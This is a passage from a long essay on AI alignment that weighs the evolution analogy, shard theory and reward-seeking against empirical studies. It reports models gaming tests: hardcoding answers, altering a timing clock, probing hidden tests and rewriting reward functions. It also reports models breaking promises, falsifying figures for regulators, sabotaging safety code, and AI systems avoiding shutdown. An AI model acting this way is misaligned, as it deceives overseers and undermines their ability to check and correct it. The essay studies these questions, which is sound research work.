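If evolution corresponds to gradient descent, the analogy has only one gap, between the training objective and the system's goals. The other two mappings include both gaps that shard theory describes. Developers may reward something other than what they want, just as human reward circuitry responds to sugar people don't need, and the system may come to pursue something other than what developers reward.

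Pope and Byrnes both prefer to compare training with learning over a human lifetime. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Pope said that brains and language models both learn mostly by predicting what comes next, and a little by reinforcement learning. Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, acknowledges that developers may also automate many training runs to find the best settings. He does not think this supports the evolution analogy, because a person still designs the learning algorithm and can read it.

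### The argument from evolution

Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) gives the best-known version of the warning. He imagines a company that trains AI systems in games and simulations. The systems pursue the goals they are given in English, let their operators shut them down and answer moral questions well. Then one of them becomes good at work far outside its training, such as biotechnology. Soares expects its abilities to carry over to new situations but its good behaviour to break down, and calls this a "sharp left turn".

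His reason is that a system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, so one that keeps improving will converge on them. Nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its designers intended. Almost any goal also gives a system a reason to avoid being shut down, so better reasoning would undermine its training to accept shutdown. Humans are his central example. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. Modern humans can, but they still don't eat for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms to prevent conception.

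Soares grants that human trainers can foresee such problems and natural selection could not. He also admits that his prediction is hard to test in advance, since he expects systems to do well on moral questions before the turn. A commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that any successful way of aligning an AI will exploit some difference between AI development and evolution. We therefore can't tell from the human example alone which methods will fail.

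Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a taste for sugar led humans to like ice cream, which did not exist when the taste evolved, and that AI systems will likewise end up preferring things their trainers never had in mind. The book calls such preferences almost impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however developers train the system. The review considers this barely justified. The ice cream example supports the claim that learned preferences are hard to predict, but the conclusion that they will almost certainly be bad for us also requires assuming that very few of the preferences training might produce are compatible with human welfare.

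### Pope's replies

In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Pope argues that selection shaped people's values only indirectly, through genes that set up their reward circuitry and way of learning. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of mental work people can.) Learning then produced the values. If we knew Anna's reward circuitry, how her brain learns and everything that has happened to her, we would learn nothing more about what she wants from her ancestors' fitness. AI training, by contrast, directly changes the network that makes the decisions.

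Pope adds that there is far more evidence about learning within a lifetime than about evolution. Billions of people have learned values under somewhat different conditions, while humans evolved once, in circumstances nobody can observe. In predicting how an AI's values will relate to its training, he gave roughly 60% of the weight to human learning, 4% to evolution, and 36% to everything else. He later moved much of that weight to results from machine learning.

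The comparison with human lifetimes is more encouraging, though it still gives some cause for concern. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without them, and Pope thinks this would remain true if the person became much more powerful. But most people would also refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward if it killed a relative. Pope concludes that humans are misaligned with their own reward circuitry. By the same reasoning, even a perfect reward function could produce a system that pursues something else, though probably something similar to what its developers rewarded.

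In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope argues that human abilities grew suddenly because culture began to preserve what individuals learned. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in twenty years, while selection makes one small change to the genome per generation. For most of history, death erased nearly everything an animal had learned. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of that learning, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than through genes. AI developers do not discard billions of learning steps each time they adjust the learning process, so they could not get a comparable jump by starting to preserve them. Pope still thinks progress could speed up sharply for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research.

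He also rejects the idea that humans were trained in the ancestral environment and then "deployed" in the modern one. Anna learned what she wants in a world with bakeries and contraception, so her learning is a new training run on new data. That is right about her learned wants, but her reward circuitry evolved in the ancestral world and now responds to almond cake. The equivalent mistake in AI would be to write a reward function for one set of tasks and keep using it for another.

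*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls it "quite a leap" to stop citing evolution altogether because one development in human history has a known cause. That standard would rule out most arguments from historical comparison. Another critic called part of Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading. Whales and songbirds also learn songs from one another, so the ability to pass on learning can't by itself explain why only humans built a civilisation.

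The question came up again when language models began reasoning at length. A reader of Pope's essay asked whether a model that reasons for a long time and is then rewarded for its answer resembles an animal that learns for a lifetime before selection acts. Another replied that training can adjust a model based on the content of its reasoning, whereas selection can't write an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also keeps what it has learned when it moves on to another problem. Both differences are real, though the first is smaller when developers reward only the final answer.

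*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) traces some of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems and how much the systems will do on their own. An improved version of the analogy, it argues, gives reasons for both reassurance and concern, but its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

### Control over every weight

The most detailed reply to the book is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose company, Mechanize, published it. Like Pope, they argue that selection can adjust only the genome, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each carrying two bits, and the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. That is about one bit for every 16,000 connections, so genes cannot set the connections individually. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already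 had 175 billion weights, and training could change any of them.

This is a better reason to think that selection could not install detailed values than to think that training will install the right ones. Training can adjust every weight and still credit the wrong feature, as in the juice calculation, where one sip gave the kitchen as much influence as the pouch. A larger network also has more ways to produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere.

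A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about this dispute, objects that engineers constantly train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. The networks do perform well on those tasks, but good performance doesn't show why they perform well, and the reason matters once the situation changes.

Barnett and colleagues argue that human learning is predictable too. If a whole culture regards lending money at interest as immoral, a person who grows up there will almost certainly agree. But the twin studies found that being raised by the same parents makes people's values only slightly more alike. Human learning seems much more predictable when nearly everyone teaches the same lesson than when only the parents teach it. Developers control far more of a model's experience than parents control of a child's, which favours Barnett and colleagues' conclusion.

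### Choosing the reward and trying again

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, another reply to the book, compares AI developers to dog breeders. Breeders choose both the environment and the behaviour they want, and within thousands of years they turned wolves into animals that rarely attack people unprompted. Developers have even more control, because they don't have to wait for useful mutations. They can also decide never to reward cruelty or cheating, whereas parents can't rewire the human reward circuitry that sometimes makes these feel good.

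The alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly wrote in 2022 that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the range of behaviour we see in humans today. He expected breeding to fail eventually, perhaps at a level of ability far beyond ours. The breeding essay describes a comparable failure, in which superintelligent dogs might build themselves a paradise full of ideal owners with no place in it for actual people.

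Developers can also test a system and retrain it if it fails. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of training runs produce a bad goal, and that a test catches 90% of those and never fails a good system. Developers who retrain until a system passes will end up with a bad one about 1.1% of the time. If systems with bad goals behave well during testing, the test catches none and the figure stays at 10%. Retraining therefore helps only to the extent that the test detects bad goals, and repeatedly training against the same test may make it less informative.

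Yudkowsky and Soares think this kind of trial and error will stop working. They argue that developers can correct their mistakes only until an AI can overpower humanity. After that a mistake is fatal, so the methods must work the first time an AI is that powerful. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a long range between powerless systems and systems that could take over the world. Nobody can easily switch off Microsoft, for example, but it can't conquer the world either. Developers could find problems in systems within that range, they argue, in time to fix them.

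Developers will learn something from the intermediate systems, but the lessons may not carry over to stronger ones, because a system that can't win a conflict has a reason to cooperate whatever its goals are. Barnett and colleagues regard this suspicion as unfalsifiable, and compare it to suspecting that a coworker who brings in cookies plans to poison everyone. But people can judge a coworker's motives from long experience with other humans, and they have much less experience with AI systems.

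### Concepts that come before reward

Pope also argues, as others had before him, that evolution could not have produced people who value genetic fitness, however strong the selection. No ancestral human had the concept, so none could value it, and selection cannot favour a trait that nobody has. Today's language models, by contrast, first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing, a stage called pretraining. By the time developers start rewarding particular behaviour, a model already has concepts such as kindness and honesty that reward could connect to its choices. As the breeding essay notes, a model can even give an excellent definition of inclusive genetic fitness.

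One objection to this argument is that most people do not want as many grandchildren as possible, even though ancestral humans knew what a grandchild was and a strong desire for them would have tracked fitness better than the mix of desires people have. A concept can therefore be available and useful for fitness without becoming the main thing people want. This may be because people who planned for grandchildren planned badly, or because no small genetic change could strengthen that one desire. Training has an advantage on the second point, since it can alter a network's use of a concept more directly than genes can.

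The breeding essay also concedes that a model can have a concept of what is good for people and not act on it. Pretrained models can imitate villains as well as saints, because both appear in what people write. Pretraining removes the obstacle that Pope describes in evolution, but training still has to connect the right concept to the model's choices and keep it connected as the model changes.

### An AI trained to value diamonds

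In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner tried to describe how ordinary training could get a powerful AI to pursue a chosen aim. The aim is deliberately simple, to make lots of diamonds. The AI in the story kills everyone, but that doesn't matter for the exercise.

The system begins by predicting data and imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds, so it has a concept of a diamond before it receives any reward. Trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects that aren't diamonds. Later it solves mazes and plays chess, always with a diamond at the end. Its tendency to seek diamonds grows stronger in every task, while its habits for solving mazes grow stronger only in mazes. It also acquires other shards, for gaining power, winning games, getting reward and, weakly, pleasing people.

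Eventually the AI understands how further training would change it. If it mostly chooses plans by how many diamonds they lead to, it will avoid changes that would make it care less about diamonds. It also notices that its shards interfere with one another. The urge to look at a nearby diamond might make it miss a brief chance to acquire a hundred others. Collecting the hundred first and looking afterwards serves both shards better. Turner calls the resulting agreement a "values handshake" and expects it to turn the shards into one stable utility function.

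*Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a discussion that began with Soares's criticism, tests each step. Soares doubts that diamonds would remain the target. A system that must think to succeed would acquire goals about thinking, and it might care about glittering things or about being near diamonds. His strongest objection is that the strength of a value in everyday life doesn't determine how reflection will change it. Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one at a time, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. If they noticed the inconsistency, they might start to care about distant victims, or decide that they had cared too much about nearby ones.

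Turner agrees that the diamond shard may fail to form properly and calls this a research question. But he argues that if the shard is strong when the system decides what to become, the system will reject any future without diamonds. This answers Soares only if the shard is strong during reflection as well as in mazes. Another participant expected that the shards closest to planning, such as those for science or power, would win. A person with an urge to eat ice cream on sight can treat the urge as a nuisance to plan around, and a reflective system might treat its interest in diamonds the same way.

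Someone else suggested that reflection is a context like any other, so trainers could reward the system for reaching the right conclusions there. Another proposal was to train a million systems with different rewards and study which came to value diamonds, though the person who proposed it warned that the systems that looked best might only be better at deception. Rewarding a system's reflections carries a similar risk, because it could learn to report the right conclusions without reaching them. A commenter on Turner's plan argued that each update is small in very large networks, and that training may strengthen every influence that fits the data instead of building on whichever formed first. If so, the early diamond shard would have less of a head start than the plan requires.

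Even a single utility function can preserve many values. Suppose a system divides 100 units of resources between diamonds, D, and games, G, and cares three times as much about diamonds. If its utility is 3D + G, it spends everything on diamonds. If each extra diamond or game matters less than the one before, as in

U = 3 log D + log G,

it spends 75 units on diamonds and 25 on games.

One detail of Turner's plan makes the first case more likely. To stop the system from settling for a few diamonds, the trainers reward it for preferring a 50% chance of five diamonds to a certain two. A system whose utility was the square root of the number of diamonds would take the certain two, because their utility is 1.41 and the gamble's expected utility is only 1.12. Training it to gamble makes additional diamonds matter almost as much as the first ones, and leaves less for everything else. Turner does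 not want a pure diamond maximiser, and thinks producing one would be extremely hard.

### The coherence of language models' preferences

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that even poor direct evidence from AI systems is now better than any analogy with evolution. Researchers have begun to test whether language models' choices fit a single scale of value.

In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of lives. They then tried to fit each model's choices with

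P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If two outcomes differ by 1 and each σ is 0.5, the model should choose the better one 92% of the time. More capable models fitted the formula better, and they less often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Their choices were not always ones their developers would endorse. GPT-4o's answers, for example, implied that lives in some countries were worth much more than lives in others.

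This is weaker evidence against a loose collection of contextual drives than it looks, because the researchers forced the models to choose. A slight bias can look like a firm preference when "equal" is not an allowed answer. Ariba Khan and colleagues reported in the same year that language models' apparent cultural preferences changed considerably with the format of the questions. Models, like people who fill in questionnaires, may also answer consistently without behaving consistently. To test shard theory, researchers would have to compare a model's choices in very different tasks, including some that require it to act and not just answer questions.

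Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026) studied models' mistakes rather than their preferences, separating errors that a model makes consistently from errors that vary between attempts at the same problem. Varying errors made up a larger share as models reasoned or acted for longer. Larger models were more consistent on easy tasks, but often not on hard ones. These results count against the idea that today's models steadily pursue one hidden goal whenever they fail. They provide little evidence about a system that can examine and rewrite its own values, the case that Turner and Soares disagree about.

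### An AI that partly cares about what is good

Soares also argues that if an AI cared about what is good in the way people care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good. This doesn't follow from the fact that people fail to maximise fitness. Parents' love has long helped pass on their genes, but parents would still love their children if the children's genes were replaced with silicon. Similarly, an AI might care about something that accompanied human welfare in training, such as signs of happiness, and later find a way to produce those signs without the welfare. The more options it had, the more the signs could diverge from welfare. Soares adds that human values are much more complicated than fitness and so harder to pass on.

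He considers the reply that an AI would need to cooperate with others, and might therefore pick up kindness and fairness as humans did. He calls this wishful thinking but defers the argument. A participant in the diamond discussion objected that most people still have children, so the human example is evidence against the prediction by Soares and his colleagues that an AI will end up not caring about humans at all. Another answered that birth rates below replacement eventually lead to no descendants, even if nobody stops caring about children.

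Suppose an AI gives human welfare a weight of 1 and its other aims a weight of 9. If its utility rises in proportion to what it spends on each, it spends nothing on people. If returns diminish, as in the logarithmic formula from the diamonds and games calculation, it spends a tenth of its resources on them. That could be enough for an excellent future if the AI controlled a great deal and its other aims didn't require harming anyone. But if the AI cares only about signs of welfare, it spends that tenth on producing the signs instead.

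The history of human drives gives some support to the worry about signs, because people's love for their children has never involved caring about genes. It is weaker evidence about how an AI would divide its resources, because although people usually spread their efforts over many aims, no one has ever had the power to remake the world around just one.

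## What trained AI systems have learned to pursue

Researchers know what an artificial network was rewarded for, can test it in situations that weren't in its training, and can change single numbers inside it to see how its behavior changes. Nobody can list every reward in Anna's life, or edit a few of her neurons and see whether she still goes to the bakery.

### Agents that chased coins, keys and cheese

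In 2022 Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and pits. The agent received reward for touching a coin, which in training was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the monsters and cleared the pits, but it often ran past the coin to the right end. This became a standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training.

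The juice calculation shows how this can happen. Whenever the agent received a reward, it had both touched a coin and travelled right, so the reward didn't favour one behaviour over the other. Travelling right was also useful from the first step, while the coin came into view only near the end. When the researchers placed the coin at random in a small percentage of the training levels, the failure became much rarer. A few training examples in which two goals diverge can therefore separate them, but only if someone anticipates the second goal early enough to include those examples.

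In another of their games, an agent learned something closer to an innate drive. It received reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, chests were plentiful and keys scarce, so picking up every key made sense. When keys were plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. Keys brought no reward themselves, but the agent pursued them because they had always led to reward.

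These results come from watching behaviour, and a reflex to press "right" would look much the same as a goal of getting to the right. In 2023 Turner, Ulisse Mini and colleagues looked inside another network from the same study, which had about 3.5 million weights and steered a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five area in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

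The mouse was more likely to take the cheese if the cheese was close to the square where the two routes split. Straight-line distance helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for path length, although the mouse could not walk through walls. The cheese seems to have influenced the mouse more when it was nearby, much as the sweets influenced Anna more when she stood beside the shelf.

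The researchers then tried to change the mouse's destination without retraining the network. They ran it on the same maze with and without cheese, recorded the difference in its internal activity, and subtracted that difference in later runs. The mouse then behaved much as if the cheese were not there, and usually headed for the corner. They also found that eleven of the 128 channels in one layer tracked where the cheese was. Raising the activity at one point in one of these channels often drew the mouse to an empty square they had chosen, though this worked less well for squares far from its usual routes.

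The maze experiment is better evidence for separate, contextual influences than anything in the human studies, because the researchers could remove one influence and see that the other persisted. It does not show how many shards there are, since the eleven channels could count as one cheese shard or eleven. The network is also tiny and encounters only mazes. Unlike today's language models, it had no way to represent reward, so it could not have pursued reward as such.

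### Cheating on a test and wanting reward

Language models often find ways to score well on a task without doing what it was meant to elicit. Most commonly, a model asked to write a program instead hardcodes the answers to the tests that will check it. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of research-engineering tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a broader set. In one case, the model was asked to speed up a program and instead altered the clock that timed it. In the tasks with more cheating, the model could usually see how METR would calculate its score, which may have prompted it to cheat.

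Newer models still do this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid code in its draft submissions to find out what was in hidden tests. With METR's standard agent software, it had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had evaluated.

Turner argued in 2022 that trained systems would not generally pursue reward, and many people took "reward hacking" as proof that this was wrong. Turner answers that the term covers two behaviors. In specification gaming, the system scores well through a solution that was not intended. In reward optimization, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that calculates reward. Turner thinks nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming.

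A reader of *Physics of RL*, an essay on how training might produce reward-seeking, gave an example that distinguishes optimizing reward from gaming the specification. Somebody who wants to be healthier builds a powerful AI and rewards it according to their heart rate, sleep and daily steps. An AI that optimizes reward might seize control of its reward signal and set it as high as possible. An AI that games the specification might leave the signal alone and force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them. The user would probably be about as unhappy with either outcome.

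The boundary between a bad solution and tampering with reward is less clear in practice. A model that alters a clock used to measure its success has gone partway towards tampering, but it may still have been treating the clock as another part of the problem.

Turner's reassessment of the 2022 essay keeps its main claims, that reward is not by definition what a trained system aims at and that a realistic reward function does not describe a goal. Turner also still expects that reinforcement learning will not produce systems that care mainly about the reward signal. To support this expectation, the reassessment cites a 2024 experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic led a model through a series of tasks that invited increasingly serious gaming, from flattering users' political views to a final task where it could rewrite its own reward function. The model rewrote it in far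 fewer than 1% of about 33,000 attempts. This supports Turner, since the opportunity was obvious and the model nearly always passed it up. But a model that had not been trained on the earlier tasks never did it in 100,000 attempts, so the training had raised the rate from zero.

Turner once argued that for reward to become a system's main goal, the system would have to start pursuing it early in training, before other values formed, and that it would not yet know what reward was. Turner has since withdrawn this argument, which still seems right about people but fails for language models. Their pretraining data includes a great deal about reinforcement learning, as well as stories about machines obsessed with their reward. A model may therefore already have thoughts about getting reward when reinforcement learning begins, and that training can strengthen them.

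For that reason and two others, Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. First, a model may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs always pursue reward, and may act on it once it sees itself as one. Second, language models have turned out to be easier to steer than Turner expected, so someone who wanted a model to put reward first could probably tell it to.

Turner still predicts that this won't happen spontaneously, and has set out what would prove the prediction wrong. Someone would have to publish an example of a system that, across varied tasks, chooses more reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time when it can't do both. The system would have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and the behaviour would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations. A second, stricter prediction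 concerns whether anyone will also show that the stereotype didn't cause the behaviour, perhaps by finding the same behaviour in a model that had never read about AI.

Many worrying systems would not meet these strict conditions. A model that cheated on every test and lied about it would not contradict Turner's prediction as long as it never tampered with the reward signal.

It is hard to tell what a model is pursuing from what it writes while working on a problem. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might mean only that X is a good answer. It might also be imitating how AIs talk in its training data, or pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. A better test would be to change what the model believes about reward and see whether its actions change.

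### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models do what their developers intend or what they think will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. A model would act the same way in either case as long as the two coincide, so the researchers made them conflict.

The researchers trained each model on thousands of invented memos, articles, transcripts and style guides that took the grader's preference for granted, until the model treated it as a fact about the world. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how an AI responded to it, because otherwise the model might just copy that AI. The researchers didn't state the preference in the prompt because capable models often recognise such statements as a test. In one example, a model identified the grader's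 stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership.

Their first attempts described only one party's preference, and this did not work. If documents say that the grader rewards a certain style of code, a model may infer that users like it too and adopt it for their sake. Even a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership changed its style after reading that European law required the change, because it reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law. So the researchers put two parties in opposition. They trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader wants a feature, such as double quotation marks, and that users want the alternative. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

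gap = logit(rate when the grader wants the feature) − logit(rate when the other party wants it),

where the rate is how often the feature appears in the model's work and logit(x) is log(x / (1 − x)). A model that followed the grader entirely would have a large positive gap, and one that paid equal attention to both parties would have a gap of about zero.

To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader and the extra training had moved it towards users. That explanation is reasonable, but if so, the method works better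 for comparing two versions of a model than as a yes-or-no test of a single one.

They used it this way on four checkpoints, or saved stages, from OpenAI's training of o3. They had 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions of conflict. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the other party was users, the leadership or European law. Gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only absorbed the documents better, those gaps should have grown too.

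The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise. It was smaller on two other sets of tasks, and in some comparisons the gap did not grow at all. The researchers don't know why, though the models may have recalled the documents less often on those tasks.

In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it cannot finish its coding assignment without it. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.

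| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A gap of 4.2 means the odds of breaking the promise were nearly 70 times as high under one belief as under the other, compared with about twice as high at the early checkpoint. In one of the late checkpoint's attempts, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that its answers were usually graded on whether the tests passed, and went on to make the promise and break it.

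The late checkpoint already broke the promise at a rate of close to 87% before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing made little difference. Nearly all of the effect came from the other belief, which made the model mostly honest even though the same documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. A disposition to follow the grader can thus produce honesty as easily as deceit, but the honesty may last only as long as the belief, which is a problem for developers. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could finish its task only by falsifying figures in a report for regulators.

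Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. They compared these models with the originals on a choice unrelated to cheating, between two ways of writing loops in Python. In gpt-oss-120b, switching the documents shifted the model's style towards the grader's by an average of 33 percentage points before the cheating training and 86 afterwards. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift was 2 points before and 15 after. Learning to cheat made both models more responsive to what they believed about the grader, but the size of the effect evidently depends a great deal on the model.

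### How much the experiment says about reward

All the o3 checkpoints came from a stage of training aimed at capability, with no safety training, and none of them is the model OpenAI released. Safety training might have reduced their attention to the grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest that it might instead just teach a model that graders reward honesty in certain situations, so that the model would behave better in those situations, but still because graders reward it.

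In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on another family of models, comparing published checkpoints of the open language model Olmo 3 from before and after a similar kind of reinforcement learning. The increase did not appear. This was one person's project on a training course, and the two training runs may differ in important ways, such as length or how easily the model could exploit the tasks. Still, the failed replication is a reason not to treat the o3 result as a general law of reinforcement learning.

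Even the o3 result does not contradict Turner, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly, as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model counts even if it pleases the grader only to protect some other aim, and it can be reward-seeking in coding tasks but not in conversation. If Anna writes an essay in the style she thinks her examiner prefers, she is reward-seeking in this sense. To be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, she would also have to rather get a high mark for an essay she never wrote than finish an essay and get no mark, and make similar choices in most other parts of her life.

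The model does not face quite that choice in the promise task. When the grader rewarded finishing, the model could break its promise and get both the reward and a finished task. When the grader rewarded honesty, the model usually gave up on finishing, which comes closer to taking reward without completing the task. But it also kept its promise, which it may have been somewhat inclined to do regardless of reward. The measure also did not require the model to interfere with the reward signal.

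The broader definition is compatible with shard theory, because considering what the grader will reward can be a learned influence like any other, strong in contexts that resemble training and weak elsewhere. A model in which this one influence controlled nearly every choice in every context would count against the theory. Højmark and colleagues tested mostly coding tasks and say that their claims apply only to the kinds of situation they tested.

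### Reasons that training strengthens along with actions

Reward usually depends on what a model does and not on why. Two models can solve the same problem, one to help the user and the other to impress the grader, and receive identical scores. Which reason becomes stronger may then depend on which was more common at the start. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* show how, using a policy-gradient rule in which the score θ of each option k changes by

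Δθₖ = α πₖ (rₖ − r̄),

where πₖ is the option's probability, rₖ its reward and r̄ the average reward. Of two options with the same reward, the more probable one gets the larger increase. That makes it more probable still, so the next increase is larger too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails a task 90% of the time, succeeds 7% of the time out of a wish to help, and succeeds 3% of the time out of a wish to score well. The reward is zero for failure and 1 for success. If training follows this rule in very small steps until the model succeeds 99% of the time, the wish to help accounts for about 96% of all attempts and the wish to score well for less than 3%. The ratio between them grows from about two to one to nearly forty to one, although both earned the same reward. If the two starting percentages had been swapped, the wish to score well would have predominated by the same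 margin, and the model's results in training would have been the same.

In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds 80% of the time and cheating always succeeds. A model that starts out mostly honest first gets better at honest work, but with enough training it switches to cheating because cheating scores higher. A good starting point can therefore determine which motive a model learns when the alternatives earn the same reward, but it only delays the worse behaviour when that behaviour earns more.

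The calculation treats each reason as an option that reward can strengthen directly. This is almost literally true for a language model that writes out its reasoning. Every word it produces is an action, so reward for the final answer also makes the words before it more likely. In 2025 Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz, Turner and colleagues found evidence of this effect. They gave a model coding problems with instructions that encouraged it to cheat on the tests, threw out every solution that cheated, and trained the model on the honest ones with the instructions removed. The model then cheated more often than it had before training. This is likely because the reasoning behind the honest solutions focused on getting the tests to pass, and the model learned that focus along with the honest code.

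The experiment used imitation of selected answers rather than reinforcement learning, but selecting answers is a crude way of rewarding them. In the terms used for people, the reward was exactly right, yet what the model came to do still diverged from what the training rewarded. This gives developers a practical reason to doubt that a perfect grader is enough.

Learning to cheat can also affect behaviour that has nothing to do with tests. Later in 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also developed harmful behaviour that nobody had rewarded. Around the time it learned to cheat, it began to cooperate with malicious users and to reason about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for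 a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

A simple version of shard theory would not predict such a spread. In the juice calculation, a reward in the kitchen had no effect in the bath because the two situations shared no features. Hardcoding a test and sabotaging a safety project also have little in common on the surface. But they are related in a model that has learned from what people write about cheats and saboteurs, and the training may have strengthened the model's general picture of itself as the kind of AI that does such things.

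The team's most effective remedies support this explanation. In one, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost all the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The actions and rewards were nearly the same as before, but the meaning of the actions had changed. Similarly, bluffing at poker doesn't affect a person the way lying to a friend does.

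In another part of the study, the researchers applied ordinary safety training based on chat-like questions. The model then gave good answers to such questions but continued to misbehave in tasks where it acted as an agent. This is closer to what Pope and Turner would predict. The training had strengthened good behaviour in situations like those where the reward arrived, much as Bouton's rats learned that a tone was harmless only in the box where the shocks had stopped. Safety training on a wider range of situations worked better.

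### Local habits against general strategies

Some researchers now want a theory that predicts which of these influences will grow, though they don't usually call them "shards". *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation inside the AI that influences its actions and that particular contexts can activate. The example, a robot that grabs trash when it sees some, comes from Turner's essay on reward, so the two terms have similar meanings. The newer definition adds a way to measure a pattern's influence, by how much the AI's actions depend on it. Subtracting the cheese from the maze network's activity was a measurement of this kind.

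*Physics of RL* asks when training should favour a habit of reasoning about the grader over the many separate skills that could earn the same reward. A model could in principle learn the right answer to every training problem without ever thinking about reward. The essay therefore treats the outcome as a competition. Let p be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about its grader, R the average reward of those attempts, and L the average reward when it relies on a skill specific to the task. In a simplified version of the model, the log-odds of reasoning about the grader change by

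Δ log(p / (1 − p)) = α p(1 − p)(R − L).

Reasoning about the grader spreads while it earns more than the local skill. The factor p(1 − p) makes the change very slow when such reasoning is rare, because training can strengthen only what the model actually does. Meanwhile the local skill improves with practice,

ΔL = λ(1 − p)(1 − L),

and as L approaches R the advantage of thinking about the grader disappears. On a single task the result is a race between the two. The general strategy wins if it starts with a large enough advantage and the local skill improves slowly. In the full model R can improve with practice as well, so the general strategy can also win from behind if it improves fast enough.

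Suppose that the model trains on many tasks at once. Each task has its own local skill, which is useless elsewhere, but the habit of asking what the grader wants carries over between tasks. Every task therefore reinforces the habit, while only one task reinforces each local skill. As an example with invented numbers, let R be 1 throughout, let L start at 0.5 in each task, and let α be twice λ. If the model begins by reasoning about the grader in 1% of attempts and trains until nothing more changes, the equations give the following results.

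| Number of different tasks | Attempts with reasoning about the grader, after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 110 | 99.8% |

Increasing the variety of tasks makes hardly any difference for a long time, and then the general strategy quickly comes to account for nearly all attempts. If it starts at 1% of attempts, it reaches half of them with about 103 tasks, compared with about 1,005 if it starts at 0.1%. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relationship in its own simulations, where plotting the number of tasks needed against the starting probability gives a roughly straight line on log-log axes. If this held for real models, making reward-seeking rarer at the start would not prevent it, because developers who kept adding tasks would eventually pass the threshold.

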